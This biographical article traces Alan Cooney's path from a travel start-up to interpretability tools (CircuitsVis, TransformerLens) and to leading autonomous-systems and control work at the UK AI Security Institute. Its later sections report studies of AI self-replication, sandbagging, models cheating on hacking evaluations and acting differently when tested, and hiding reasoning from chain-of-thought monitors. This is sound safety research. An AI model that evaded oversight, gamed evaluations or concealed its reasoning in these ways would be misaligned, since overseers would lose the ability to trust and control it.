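# Alan Cooney: from interpretability software to the UK AI Security Institute

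## From investment consulting to AI safety research

Alan Cooney leads research on autonomous systems at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the part of the British government that tests advanced AI models. An autonomous system here is an AI that carries out long tasks with little human direction. His title in February 2026 was Head of Autonomous Systems & Control, according to his AISI staff entry, *Alan Cooney*. Before moving into AI safety, Cooney was an investment consultant and a start-up founder. He joined a research training programme in 2022 and has since written software that other researchers use to look inside language models.

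Cooney trained in mechanistic interpretability, which uses a trained neural network's weights and internal signals to work out what algorithms it has learned. A training procedure produces these algorithms by adjusting the weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, a little at a time until the network does its task well. Its makers then have a working system but no account of how it works. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Neel Nanda, who mentored Cooney, compared the job to recovering the source code of a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read. Nanda was mainly interested in understanding a single saved copy of the finished network, "even if this takes a lot of time and a lot of effort".

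Cooney's later work relies on studying models from the outside. A capability evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI system can do. In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed models. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Evaluators can also misjudge a model's abilities, usually by underestimating them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and includes it among the institute's possible research projects.

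MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) Cooney was a scholar in the programme and later became a mentor.

Cooney was interested in AI safety before AISI existed. The government announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own account, in 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release, but it has no power to block a release. In the founding paper, the UK government said the institute would not act as a regulator or certify systems as "safe". It set four priorities for early evaluations: skills that help criminals or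 weapon-makers, harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of human control. The fourth, which is the closest to Cooney's job, covers a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people try to intervene.

### Consulting and Skyhook

Almost everything public about Cooney's first career comes from one sentence. According to MATS's *Alan Cooney*, his alumni page, he was "an investment consultant and start-up founder" before AI safety, and his company Skyhook was sold in 2023. Nearly identical wording appears in OECD's *Alan Cooney*, a speaker profile for a 2024 conference on AI and work, and on his mentor page, also titled MATS's *Alan Cooney*. This suggests that both organisations used one biography, most likely supplied by Cooney himself, so the repetition does little to confirm the facts.

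Investment consultants advise pension funds, charities and other institutions on where to put their money. The biography omits which firm Cooney worked for, whom he advised and when.

Skyhook is easier to trace, although several unrelated companies share the name, including an American location-technology firm. The one that fits Cooney sold adventure holidays. Wellfound's *Skyhook careers*, an entry on a recruitment site for start-ups, lists an Alan Cooney and describes a marketplace where customers booked trips run by local guides. A typical trip was a hike to the summit of Mount Toubkal in Morocco with nights in Berber guest houses. The company also built tools that the guides used to design trips and manage their businesses. It claimed in the entry that many guides had come to depend on Skyhook as their only source of income, and that hotels had been built just for its guests. It had between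 one and ten staff.

A matching name on a recruitment site is weak evidence by itself, but public code records support the link. On npm, a public registry where JavaScript programmers share packages, the team at the travel company Skyhook published a small logging tool under the label "skyhookadventure". One of its two listed collaborators is an account called alan-cooney, whose other packages include a connector to Trust My Travel, a payment service for the travel trade, and a generator of identification codes in Skyhook's preferred format. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists a repository of AI interpretability code, created on 27 October 2023, that was originally under the username alan-cooney. Two people could hold the same username on different sites, but very probably the Skyhook programmer is the AI researcher Alan Cooney, and the travel company is the Skyhook he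 founded.

If so, the packages show that Cooney wrote software for his own company, which the biography doesn't mention. Several support services on Amazon's cloud: a template for deploying them, a client that signs requests, and a tool that passes database changes to other programs. Others help programmers test such services. This is ordinary commercial engineering, far from AI research, but it was also practice in building tools for other programmers, and his later contributions to interpretability were tools.

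None of these sources gives Skyhook's founding date, its buyer, or the price and month of the sale. npm gives only relative ages, such as "4 years ago". Wellfound lists Cooney without a job title, and the only description of his role, "founder", does not show whether he had partners or stayed until the sale.

### MATS and Neel Nanda

Cooney entered AI safety research through MATS in 2022. The MATS alumni page lists him in the Autumn 2022 cohort but describes the Summer 2022 one, which MATS calls its first full-scale programme. That summer, 31 scholars and 7 mentors took part, spending five weeks online and then eight weeks in person in Berkeley, California. Scholars did independent research under their mentors, went to seminars and got to know other people working on AI safety nearby.

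Autumn is more likely to be the right season, because the biography is about Cooney personally, while the paragraph on the summer reads like standard text that MATS could have attached to many alumni. The mentors are weak evidence for the same conclusion. MATS names OpenAI, ARC, MIRI, EleutherAI and Aligned AI among the organisations that supplied mentors that summer, and Nanda's career, as Filan outlined it, included none of them, though the list is only a selection. The summer's figures are therefore a guide to what MATS asked of its scholars in 2022, but not to the size or timetable of Cooney's own cohort.

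All three versions of the biography also call Cooney's mentor, Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher. That was true when they were written, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Nanda, a co-author, at DeepMind. But he had not yet joined in autumn 2022. When Filan recorded the interview released in February 2023, Nanda had left the AI company Anthropic, was working independently, and was about to join DeepMind. So for at least part of this period, Cooney's mentor was an independent researcher, who was also producing teaching material to bring new people into the field.

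Nanda's research at the time gives a fair idea of what a newcomer would have had to absorb. One strand, from his time at Anthropic, concerned induction heads. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, contains many attention heads, components that let each position in a text draw on earlier positions. An induction head uses them to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose "Mount" was followed by "Toubkal" near the start of a text. When "Mount" comes up again, the head finds the earlier occurrence, looks at the word after it, and makes "Toubkal" a more likely prediction. Nanda and his colleagues first found this mechanism in tiny models with two layers, and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. (GPT-3, for comparison, had 175 billion.)

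That result matters because much of the field's early work used toy models, and an explanation that held only for toy models would be of little use for safety. Nanda told Filan that induction heads were the main evidence that findings carry over to larger models, and that he was otherwise "confused" about how far they would carry over.

The other strand was grokking. A small network sometimes memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly begins to get the new ones right. Nanda studied a network that had learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: add *a* and *b*, then keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. By taking the trained network apart he found that it treats each number as an angle. It computes sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/*p*, and combines them with a school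 identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The sine has a matching identity. The network uses the two results to give each candidate answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder. Using several values of *w* at once makes the right answer stand out from its neighbours. Once Nanda knew the algorithm, he could go back through training and see it form gradually, well before the sudden jump in performance. He told Filan that he had set out to understand the final network, and that what happened during training "just fell out".

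Nanda wanted this level of detail, even for a network that only does clock arithmetic, because a future system might behave well whether it was aligned or had learned to deceive the people training it, and its outward behaviour may not be enough to tell which. He thought of success as a matter of degree. If a large team needed two years to find signs of misalignment in one system, that would be "reasonably useful"; a check that took a day would be more useful, and an automatic check more useful still. He also had a serious concern that understanding networks could help people build stronger ones. He mentioned a new architecture, S4, whose designers had compared it with induction heads and may have taken inspiration from them. This was his best guess at how his own work might do harm.

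Cooney's research topic as a scholar is unknown, since the biography gives no detail beyond his mentor's name. However, the tutorial for Nanda's TransformerLens software library is good evidence of the connection. The tutorial, *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, uses "Alan Cooney's CircuitsVis library" to show pictures of a model's attention.

### Stanford, and two careers at once

The OECD profile and the MATS mentor page both say Cooney completed "Stanford's Machine Learning and Alignment Theory Scholars Programme". This is almost certainly MATS with its name slightly rearranged, not a university course. In its early years the programme was called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS's own site also has a version of the biography that describes the programme without mentioning Stanford, and both versions name Nanda as the supervisor. There is no reason to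 credit Cooney with a Stanford qualification or a second programme.

The order of events is a bigger problem. Cooney was a MATS scholar in 2022 and Skyhook was sold in 2023, so he began his training before the sale, whichever cohort he belonged to. All three versions put consulting and Skyhook "prior to working in AI safety", which suggests that he sold his company and then changed field. The phrase is accurate if "working" means paid employment at AISI, which did not exist under that name until November 2023.

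It is harder to judge how much the two careers competed for his time. He may have handed over the running of Skyhook well before the sale, or he may have been closing the deal in the evenings. If the autumn programme resembled the summer one, with thirteen weeks of research, eight of them in Berkeley, it would have been difficult to run a company of ten people or fewer alongside it. This makes an early handover plausible but doesn't establish that it happened.

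The table puts the career in order, with one source for each row.

| Date | Role or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Investment consultant, employer unknown | MATS, alumni page |
| Unknown | Founder of Skyhook | OECD |
| Autumn 2022 | MATS scholar, with Neel Nanda as mentor | MATS, alumni page |
| 2023, month unknown | Sale of Skyhook, buyer unknown | OECD |
| 27 October 2023 | Interpretability code repository (link to Cooney by username only) | Ecosyste.ms |
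| In post in 2024, start unknown | Head of Autonomous Systems, AISI | OECD |
| In post in February 2026, start unknown | Head of Autonomous Systems & Control, AISI | AI Security Institute |
| Unknown | MATS mentor | MATS, mentor page |

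## Software for looking inside language models: CircuitsVis and TransformerLens

Cooney's known interpretability work is software. He wrote CircuitsVis, which draws interactive pictures of a language model's internal signals, and a library for training sparse autoencoders, which break those signals into simpler parts. He also contributed to TransformerLens, his MATS mentor Nanda's library for extracting the signals from the model.

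A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a score for every token that might come next. To produce these scores, it computes a huge number of intermediate values, called activations. Tools for running models normally return only the scores, because most users don't need the activations. Nanda ran into this limitation after he left Anthropic, where researchers had an in-house tool, Garcon, for examining activations. On TransformerLens's package page, he praised the open-source software for using and training models but complained that there was "very little to dig into their internals". So he wrote TransformerLens, which he first called EasyTransformer, with an interface heavily influenced by Garcon.

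### Reading and changing activations

TransformerLens's tutorial uses GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that runs easily on modest hardware. One line of code loads the model. Another runs a text through it and saves every activation in a cache, where the researcher can look each one up by name and layer. The tutorial's sample sentence is 33 tokens long. For the first layer, the cache holds 12 tables of attention patterns, one for each attention head, each with 33 rows and 33 columns.

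The researcher can also change an activation while the model is running by writing a hook, a function that the library calls when the computation reaches a chosen point. The hook receives the activation and can return a different one, which the model then uses. In the tutorial, a hook switches off one head in the first layer by setting its output values to zero. The tutorial's text mentions head 7, but its code switches off head 8. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, rises from 3.999 to 4.117. The probability the model typically gives the correct token therefore falls from about 1.8% to 1.6%, so the head was helping a little with this sentence. Hooks stay in place until something removes them, and one left behind by a crashed experiment can distort the next one's results.

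Switching off a head shows roughly how much it matters, but not what information it carries. To find that out, the tutorial uses activation patching, which needs two prompts that differ in one word. Both begin "After John and Mary went to the store". The first continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". The second continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "Mary".

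The tutorial subtracts the model's score for "Mary" from its score for "John". The difference is 4.276 on the first prompt, which makes "John" about 72 times as likely as "Mary". On the second it is −2.738, and "Mary" is about 15 times as likely. The researcher then runs the second prompt again, but replaces the activations at one layer and one position with those saved from the first prompt. The effect of the patch is

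(new difference + 2.738) / (4.276 + 2.738)

A result of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the first prompt's answer. Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the model holds the information about who gave the milk. The information stays at the giver's name through the early layers. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (the library counts from zero) then move it to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

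### Calculating an attention pattern

Attention heads are the only parts of GPT-2 that move information between positions. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another token's key to set how much of the other token's value to bring over. With the queries as the rows of a table Q and the keys as the rows of a table K, the attention pattern is

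softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where *d* is the length of each query and key. Each entry in QKᵀ is a score, found by multiplying a query and a key number by number and adding up the results. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing just because the lists are long. The softmax then turns each row of scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total.

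Before the softmax, GPT-2 applies a mask that sets every score for a later position to minus infinity, so that the position's share becomes zero. GPT-2 learned by predicting the next token, and without the mask it could have copied that token from the text.

As an invented example, suppose the text is "Mary gave milk", each word is one token, and *d* is 4, so √*d* is 2. If the query for "milk" is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the key for "Mary" is (1, 3, 1, 1), their product is 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 2. If "milk" scores 0 with "gave" and 1 with itself, then *e*² = 7.39, *e*⁰ = 1 and *e*¹ = 2.72 add up to 11.11, and the shares for "Mary", "gave" and "milk" are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

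Suppose "gave" has attention scores of 1 with "Mary", 0 with itself and 3 with "milk". The mask removes the score for "milk", and the other two become shares of 73% and 27%. Without the mask, "milk" would get 84% of the attention. "Mary" comes first, so it can only attend to itself.

| Attention from | to Mary | to gave | to milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gave | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
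| milk | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The head then mixes the values in these proportions, so about two-thirds of what it brings to "milk" comes from "Mary".

In GPT-2 Small the lists are 64 numbers long. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, according to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), so it produces 144 of these tables for every text. The tables for the tutorial's 33-token sentence contain 156,816 numbers. Nearly half are zeros from the mask, but there are still too many to take in as a list.

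### CircuitsVis

CircuitsVis draws a model's attention patterns as small grids, one for each head. A researcher working in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, passes the tokens and attention patterns to one Python function, and the grids appear below the code. Hovering over a token or head shows its attention, and clicking keeps it selected.

The tutorial uses these drawings to check a search for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. It feeds the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. In the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier copy, which is always 49 places back. The tutorial averages each head's attention at that distance, and head 5 in layer 5 scores very highly. CircuitsVis then draws this head's pattern on a shorter random sequence, where the behaviour appears as a diagonal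 stripe. A drawing like this only shows where a head takes information from. To find out whether the model's answer depends on that information, the researcher has to use hooks to change something inside the model.

Cooney built the visualizations in React, a JavaScript library for making web pages, but most interpretability researchers write Python. Each visualization therefore has a short Python function that inserts web code into the notebook, with the data and a link to the program that the browser runs to display it. The visualizations also work on ordinary web pages.

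The code repository dates from 5 November 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *CircuitsVis*, so Cooney started it at about the time of his MATS cohort. He modelled it on PySvelte, an Anthropic library that the tutorial describes as unmaintained and keeps only as a backup. The general idea dates back to at least 2019, when *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* presented a tool that drew every head as a thumbnail, with a row for each layer, so users could quickly see that some heads in the first layer attended to the current token and others to the first token. Cooney's contribution was mostly practical. Researchers could install his version with one command and add their own drawings.

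ClickHouse's *circuitsvis*, an entry in a catalogue of Python packages, lists Cooney as the author. The recommended citation in the project's README, its introductory page, names "Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda" and gives the year as 2023. Cooney did most of the programming. By about mid-2024 he had submitted 25 of the project's 64 pull requests, or proposed changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / alan-cooney / CircuitsVis issue stats*. Nanda had submitted four and an automatic updating tool 18, so Cooney was responsible for more than half of those made by people.

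The titles in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / alan-cooney/CircuitsVis issues and pull requests* suggest who did what. Cooney added the attention drawings and views that colour each token according to a number and show how strongly individual neurons respond to a text. Nanda, his mentor, added a view of the probabilities behind the model's predictions. Nanda also filed more bug reports and requests than anyone else, 8 out of 25, including a complaint that the drawings were slow to load. Cooney seems to have built the tool and Nanda seems to have used it a lot. Cooney's last listed changes date from about the end of 2023.

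On 23 March 2025, CircuitsVis had 235 stars on GitHub, which are roughly bookmarks, and 35 forks, which are copies made by other programmers. Those counts are small by the standards of popular software, but the number of users is probably higher than they suggest, because running the TransformerLens tutorial online installs CircuitsVis automatically.

### Cooney's part in TransformerLens

CircuitsVis has moved from Cooney's own GitHub account to the one that hosts TransformerLens, and the tutorial uses his drawings. The evidence supports calling him a contributor to TransformerLens, but not a maintainer, who would review other people's changes, fix faults and publish releases.

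Nanda created TransformerLens. The package page for version 1.6.1 lists Joseph Bloom as its maintainer, MATS's *Joseph Bloom* calls him a former maintainer, and the project's recommended citation is to Nanda and Bloom. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, recalled that Bloom asked him at the end of March 2024 to take over as primary maintainer, and that he started in April. Jonah Larson, who had worked with Meyer elsewhere, replaced him as primary maintainer in February 2026. The project's current README lists both Meyer and Larson as maintainers.

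Cooney's contributions to TransformerLens appear in its release notes. Safety, a company that checks Python packages for security flaws, keeps a copy, *Transformer-lens*, that lists three changes under his username in versions 1.0.0 and 1.1.0. He added a ready-made development environment, updated a tool that reads version numbers, and made the project's own version numbering clearer. A fourth change, "Clean up project config", is the only one Safety lists for version 1.12.0. He submitted it around the end of 2023, judging by the age of the next entry in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*.

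All four changes helped TransformerLens developers but did not change how the software analyses a model. They resemble his work on CircuitsVis, which offers the same one-click development environment, described in the same words.

Cooney may also have helped maintain the library in its early months. The notes for version 1.0.0 list first-time contributors and he isn't among them, so he had probably contributed before. Bloom first contributed in version 1.2, so someone else must have maintained the library until then, most likely Nanda, perhaps with Cooney's help. One release consisted entirely of Cooney's tidying, which is a little odd, and he may have had permission to publish it himself. But none of this shows that he reviewed other people's work or issued a release, and the versions of the project's page that name a maintainer don't name him.

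Judging by the code, Cooney collaborated only a little with Bloom. Both contributed to TransformerLens, and Bloom filed one issue on Cooney's sparse autoencoder library. They later became colleagues at AISI, where Bloom is Head of Model Transparency.

### The sparse autoencoder library

The sparse autoencoder library's repository first appeared under Cooney's username on 27 October 2023. He submitted 92 of its 120 pull requests and is its only listed maintainer, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ai-safety-foundation / sparse_autoencoder issue stats*.

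The library deals with a difficulty that attention drawings leave untouched. A single activation often plays a part in representing several unrelated things, so looking at it alone reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which it learns in training. In a standard version, it computes

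*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* records how much of each dictionary item is present, each column of *D* is one item, and *x̂* is the network's reconstruction of *x*. *W*, *b* and *c* are further numbers that the network learns. Training makes the following total as small as it can:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the entries in *f*)

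The first part penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most entries in *f* to zero, so that the network describes each activation with few items, and λ sets the balance between the two. Making *f* tiny and *D* enormous would lower the second part without using fewer items, so Cooney's library fixes the length of every column in *D* at 1. It also restarts "dead" items, which have stopped responding to anything.

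By default, the library follows the method of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper, and collects activations through a TransformerLens hook. It had 132 stars in July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Sparse Autoencoder*. Its last change was on 1 April 2024, in the first year for which there is a record of Cooney at AISI. Around that time, the TransformerLens README recommended SAELens, Bloom's library, for the same job, according to a copy kept as Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens*.

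### TransformerLens in 2026

Version 3.0 of TransformerLens came out on 17 April 2026 with a new main interface, TransformerBridge. Nanda's original design fitted every supported model into a single transformer program. Researchers could write an experiment once and run it on any supported model, but each new type of model took a lot of work to add, and small differences from the original model caused bugs. Larson (2026) explained in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library had fallen behind the models people wanted to study.

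TransformerBridge instead runs a model's existing code from Hugging Face, a company whose software and website many developers use to share models. An adapter for each type of model attaches the hooks and gives them standard names. By the project's own count on Manifund, a funding site, version 3.0 supported 48 types and about 9,000 individual models at its release, compared with about 200 models for version 2. Not all of them have been checked to the same extent, and Larson's team publishes a list of those it has tested from end to end. The total is now more than 9,000 models of over 50 types, according to TransformerLens's README.

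Researchers repeating older experiments with TransformerBridge, the new interface, may get different activations unless they turn on a compatibility setting. The old interface converted a model's weights into a more convenient form when loading it, and TransformerBridge does not. Code written for the old interface still runs, but Larson intends to remove that interface in the next major version. TransformerBridge also has experimental support for Mamba, a family of models without attention heads. For Mamba-2, it can calculate an equivalent attention table, which researchers can compare with those from a transformer.

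## Leading work on autonomous systems at the UK institute

By the end of 2024, Cooney had moved from interpretability software to become Head of Autonomous Systems at AISI, according to his OECD speaker profile. His joining date isn't public, but AISI only opened in November 2023, so he reached the post within little more than a year of its opening.

A copy of his AISI staff entry from 21 February 2026 shows that his title had gained the words "& Control". Control means measures that detect, restrict or counteract an AI model that may be working against the people who run it. His job had apparently widened from finding out what AI agents can do to include finding ways to stop them from doing harm.

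His role after that is unclear. MATS described him as a researcher at AISI on his mentor page in March 2026 and again in a mentor listing from 24 May. Both times, MATS put that label above his old biography, in which he still leads the autonomous systems work.

Meanwhile AISI was reorganising both areas named in his job title. In February it advertised for a technical lead, at £105,000 a year, to run its evaluations of hacking and autonomy together (*Head of Cyber and Autonomous Systems*). In the advert, control is a separate area with its own lead. By May, control work was in the Red Team, which attacks AI safeguards to find their weaknesses. Xander Davies led that team, and AISI was advertising for someone to run the team's control group (*Sub Team Lead*). The merged cyber and autonomy team was still recruiting on 30 July (*Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*).

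None of the adverts mentions Cooney. AISI may have split his job in two while he went back to research, or "researcher" may just be how MATS labels its mentors. The first explanation seems a little more likely, because the two adverts appeared within three months of each other and together covered his whole title. The last firm date for him in any head role is 21 February 2026, and the latest evidence of him at AISI is the listing from 24 May.

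### The team's remit

According to Cooney's biography, his team assesses the capabilities and risks of models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In November 2024, AISI named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute as a whole to test their most advanced models. The autonomous systems work stood apart for its interest in agents, AI systems that carry out a sequence of actions by themselves. AISI made agents one of its three testing priorities in October 2024, alongside misuse and effects on society.

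AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, gives the fullest account of the team's work. The team wanted to know whether a model could get round human restrictions and oversight, and whether it would be inclined to try. A model may be able to escape control without ever trying to, in which case safety depends on its continued good behaviour. It may also try and always fail, but then it is safe only until it becomes more capable. The team aimed to check that a model's controls and alignment were good enough for its abilities.

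Most of the published results concern what AI systems are able to do. The agenda also included plans to test whether these systems could secretly weaken security at the companies that build them.

### From a risk to a success rate

The team's evaluations started from a possible disaster. AISI mapped the ways one might happen using two methods borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Fault tree analysis begins with the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. System-theoretic process analysis examines how people and machines keep a system under control, and where an instruction or a warning could go wrong. The team also talked to AI companies about their existing and planned safeguards, then sketched the argument that a system with those safeguards would be safe and looked for gaps in it. An AI ability that would invalidate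 the argument was a good candidate for testing.

Such an ability is usually too broad to test at once, so the team split it into smaller ones and drew them as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes and arrows in which no path leads back to its start. In a harmless example, an agent organising a trek has to hire a guide and book a guest house, and both require a payment. Payment is therefore one box with arrows to two others, and a single test of it is informative about both. Splitting the ability up also lets evaluators see progress on the parts well before any model can manage the whole.

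The team then wrote tasks for the smaller abilities, often with mock websites and networks for the agent to work in, and tested models on them before and after release. A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and divide up a job. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the score, so a score reflects both the model and its scaffold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with a basic scaffold.

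Agents don't always do the same thing twice, so AISI normally gave each model ten attempts at every task. If it succeeds *k* times, its success rate on that task is *k*/10. The overall score is the average of these rates over all *n* tasks, and the margin of uncertainty, or standard error, is

*s*/√*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the task rates, a measure of how widely they vary. As an invented example, suppose a model succeeds 9, 6, 3 and 0 times on four tasks. Its average is 45%. The standard deviation is about 39 percentage points, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of about 19 points. Giving the model a hundred attempts at each task would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the differences between tasks. The evaluators would need more tasks.

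### Results up to 2025

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. AISI listed no newer edition among its posts by 25 November 2026. The main results on autonomy, with a related one on hacking, are these:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks of over an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | 42%, mid-2025 |
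| Success on 11 self-replication tests | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Length of hacking task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |

These results are for the most capable models of each period, so they show how far the frontier moved rather than how a typical model performed.

The hour in the first row is how long experts estimated a human expert would need, not a measured time, and the AI may take more or less. The tasks were also "well-scoped", meaning that the agent had a clearly defined job. Much real software work begins with working out what the job is, and a 42% success rate on clear tasks is a poor guide to how an agent would handle that step.

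Still, the improvement was fast, and models also improved quickly on the hacking tests. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, which it treated as an upper bound on the doubling time. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length was doubling every few months, that the pace had increased, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The best models of late 2026 would probably score well above the 2025 autonomy results.

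Self-replication is the ability of an AI system to make working copies of itself on other computers. It matters for control because shutting down one copy would no longer stop the system. AISI tested simplified versions of the skills self-replication would require, using 11 of the 20 evaluations in its RepliBench benchmark. Scores rose from under 5%, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. With only 11 tests, the standard error on a score of 60% could be as large as 15 points if a model always passed some and always failed the others, but the rise is far too big to be chance.

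The average hides an important difference. Models did best on the early stages of the process and struggled with the later ones, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They would have to get through several stages in a row without anyone noticing. If a process had four stages and a model had a 60% chance at each, independently of the others, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. (An agent that could retry its failures would do better.)

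AISI also cautioned that success on its simplified tests doesn't guarantee that a model could copy itself in the real world. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model would try to, and AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

### Scores that are too low or too high

AISI expected its scores to be too low, because it often couldn't fine-tune the models (give them extra training for a task) and didn't always build a special scaffold or let them use as much computing power as they could. In 2026 it found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to be moving. Part of any trend may therefore come from the limit the evaluators chose.

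A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some models can do this when told to. To find out whether any did it unprompted, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no written reasoning about intending to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. This is somewhat reassuring, but the monitor could have missed a model that kept the intention out of its written reasoning.

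Cheating pushes scores the other way. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. The finding doesn't cover the autonomy tests, but on any task that is scored automatically, an agent may be able to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the work. Evaluators can't tell from the success rate alone whether this happened, so they have to read what the agent did.

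### Cooney's own contribution

Cooney led the team, but he should not get credit for all of this work on that basis alone. AISI's long list of contributors to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not include him.

Cooney is directly connected to the self-replication results through the 2025 RepliBench paper. Asa Cooper Stickland, a research scientist at AISI, names him as the last of the paper's ten authors in *Asa Cooper Stickland*, a personal website. Three of the others, Jake Pencharz, Michael Schmatz and Ben Millwood, are among the report's contributors. In machine learning, the last author is often the senior person who supervised the project, which would fit a head of team, but the author order doesn't show which parts Cooney designed or wrote. He has also researched how to oversee AI systems, including with Bloom, Taylor and colleagues in *White Box Control at UK AISI*.

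His publication record is short. MATS lists his h-index as 3, meaning three of his papers have at least three citations each. Even if that figure is out of date, his influence at AISI seems to have come more from running a team than from writing papers.

### Mentoring at MATS

By March 2026 Cooney was offering to supervise newcomers in MATS, the programme that had trained him. MATS describes his projects as empirical research on AI control and monitoring, for which scholars who mainly want to do conceptual work are "not a good fit". His scholars would run experiments on AI systems rather than, for example, develop a theory of why an AI might deceive people.

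He meets each scholar for an hour a week to go through their research log and give general guidance. Between meetings he likes daily updates on Slack, and he usually answers questions within two days. By default he proposes several projects for the scholar to choose from, but scholars can suggest their own. They do most of the work alone, with enough contact for him to notice when a project has gone wrong.

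He firmly requires only an existing interest in AI safety and experience programming in Python or a similar language. Previous AI research on any subject helps, as do stronger Python skills, which are essential for some of his projects. He also values familiarity with control research and with two of AISI's free tools, Inspect (for running evaluations) and ControlArena (for control experiments). Cooney himself would probably have met both firm requirements in 2022, when he had built software for a travel company and had no known research experience.

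### Public views

Cooney's personal views on AI risk are largely undocumented. He has no known published interviews, and the OECD's profile lists him as a conference speaker without giving the subject of his talk.

Cooney's name is on one known statement, a position paper from July 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that AI companies should try to preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, a safeguard they could easily lose by accident. The chain of thought is the text in which many recent models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. A second AI system can read it and flag signs of bad intentions. The signs are sometimes obvious, as when models about to exploit a flaw in their training wrote "Let's hack".

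The argument for relying on this text comes from the design of transformers. While a transformer processes a token, information can only move from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it back in. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, where people can usually understand it. But Korbak and colleagues cautioned that a model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the rest in its activations, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all.

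They also thought the safeguard was fragile. If a company trains a model to make its reasoning look good, the text may become a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. New designs might also let models reason at length without words. They therefore recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model. They did not recommend protecting the chain of thought in every case, because training a model's reasoning directly might make the model much better aligned, which could justify a small loss of visibility.

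Cooney was one of 41 authors, including Nanda and Bloom, who signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. His name is in an alphabetical part of the list, so its position doesn't show how much he contributed. His signature is fair evidence that he takes misbehaviour by AI agents seriously and thinks that monitoring them is worthwhile but unreliable. The paper gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or when one might happen, and no published estimate by Cooney has been found.
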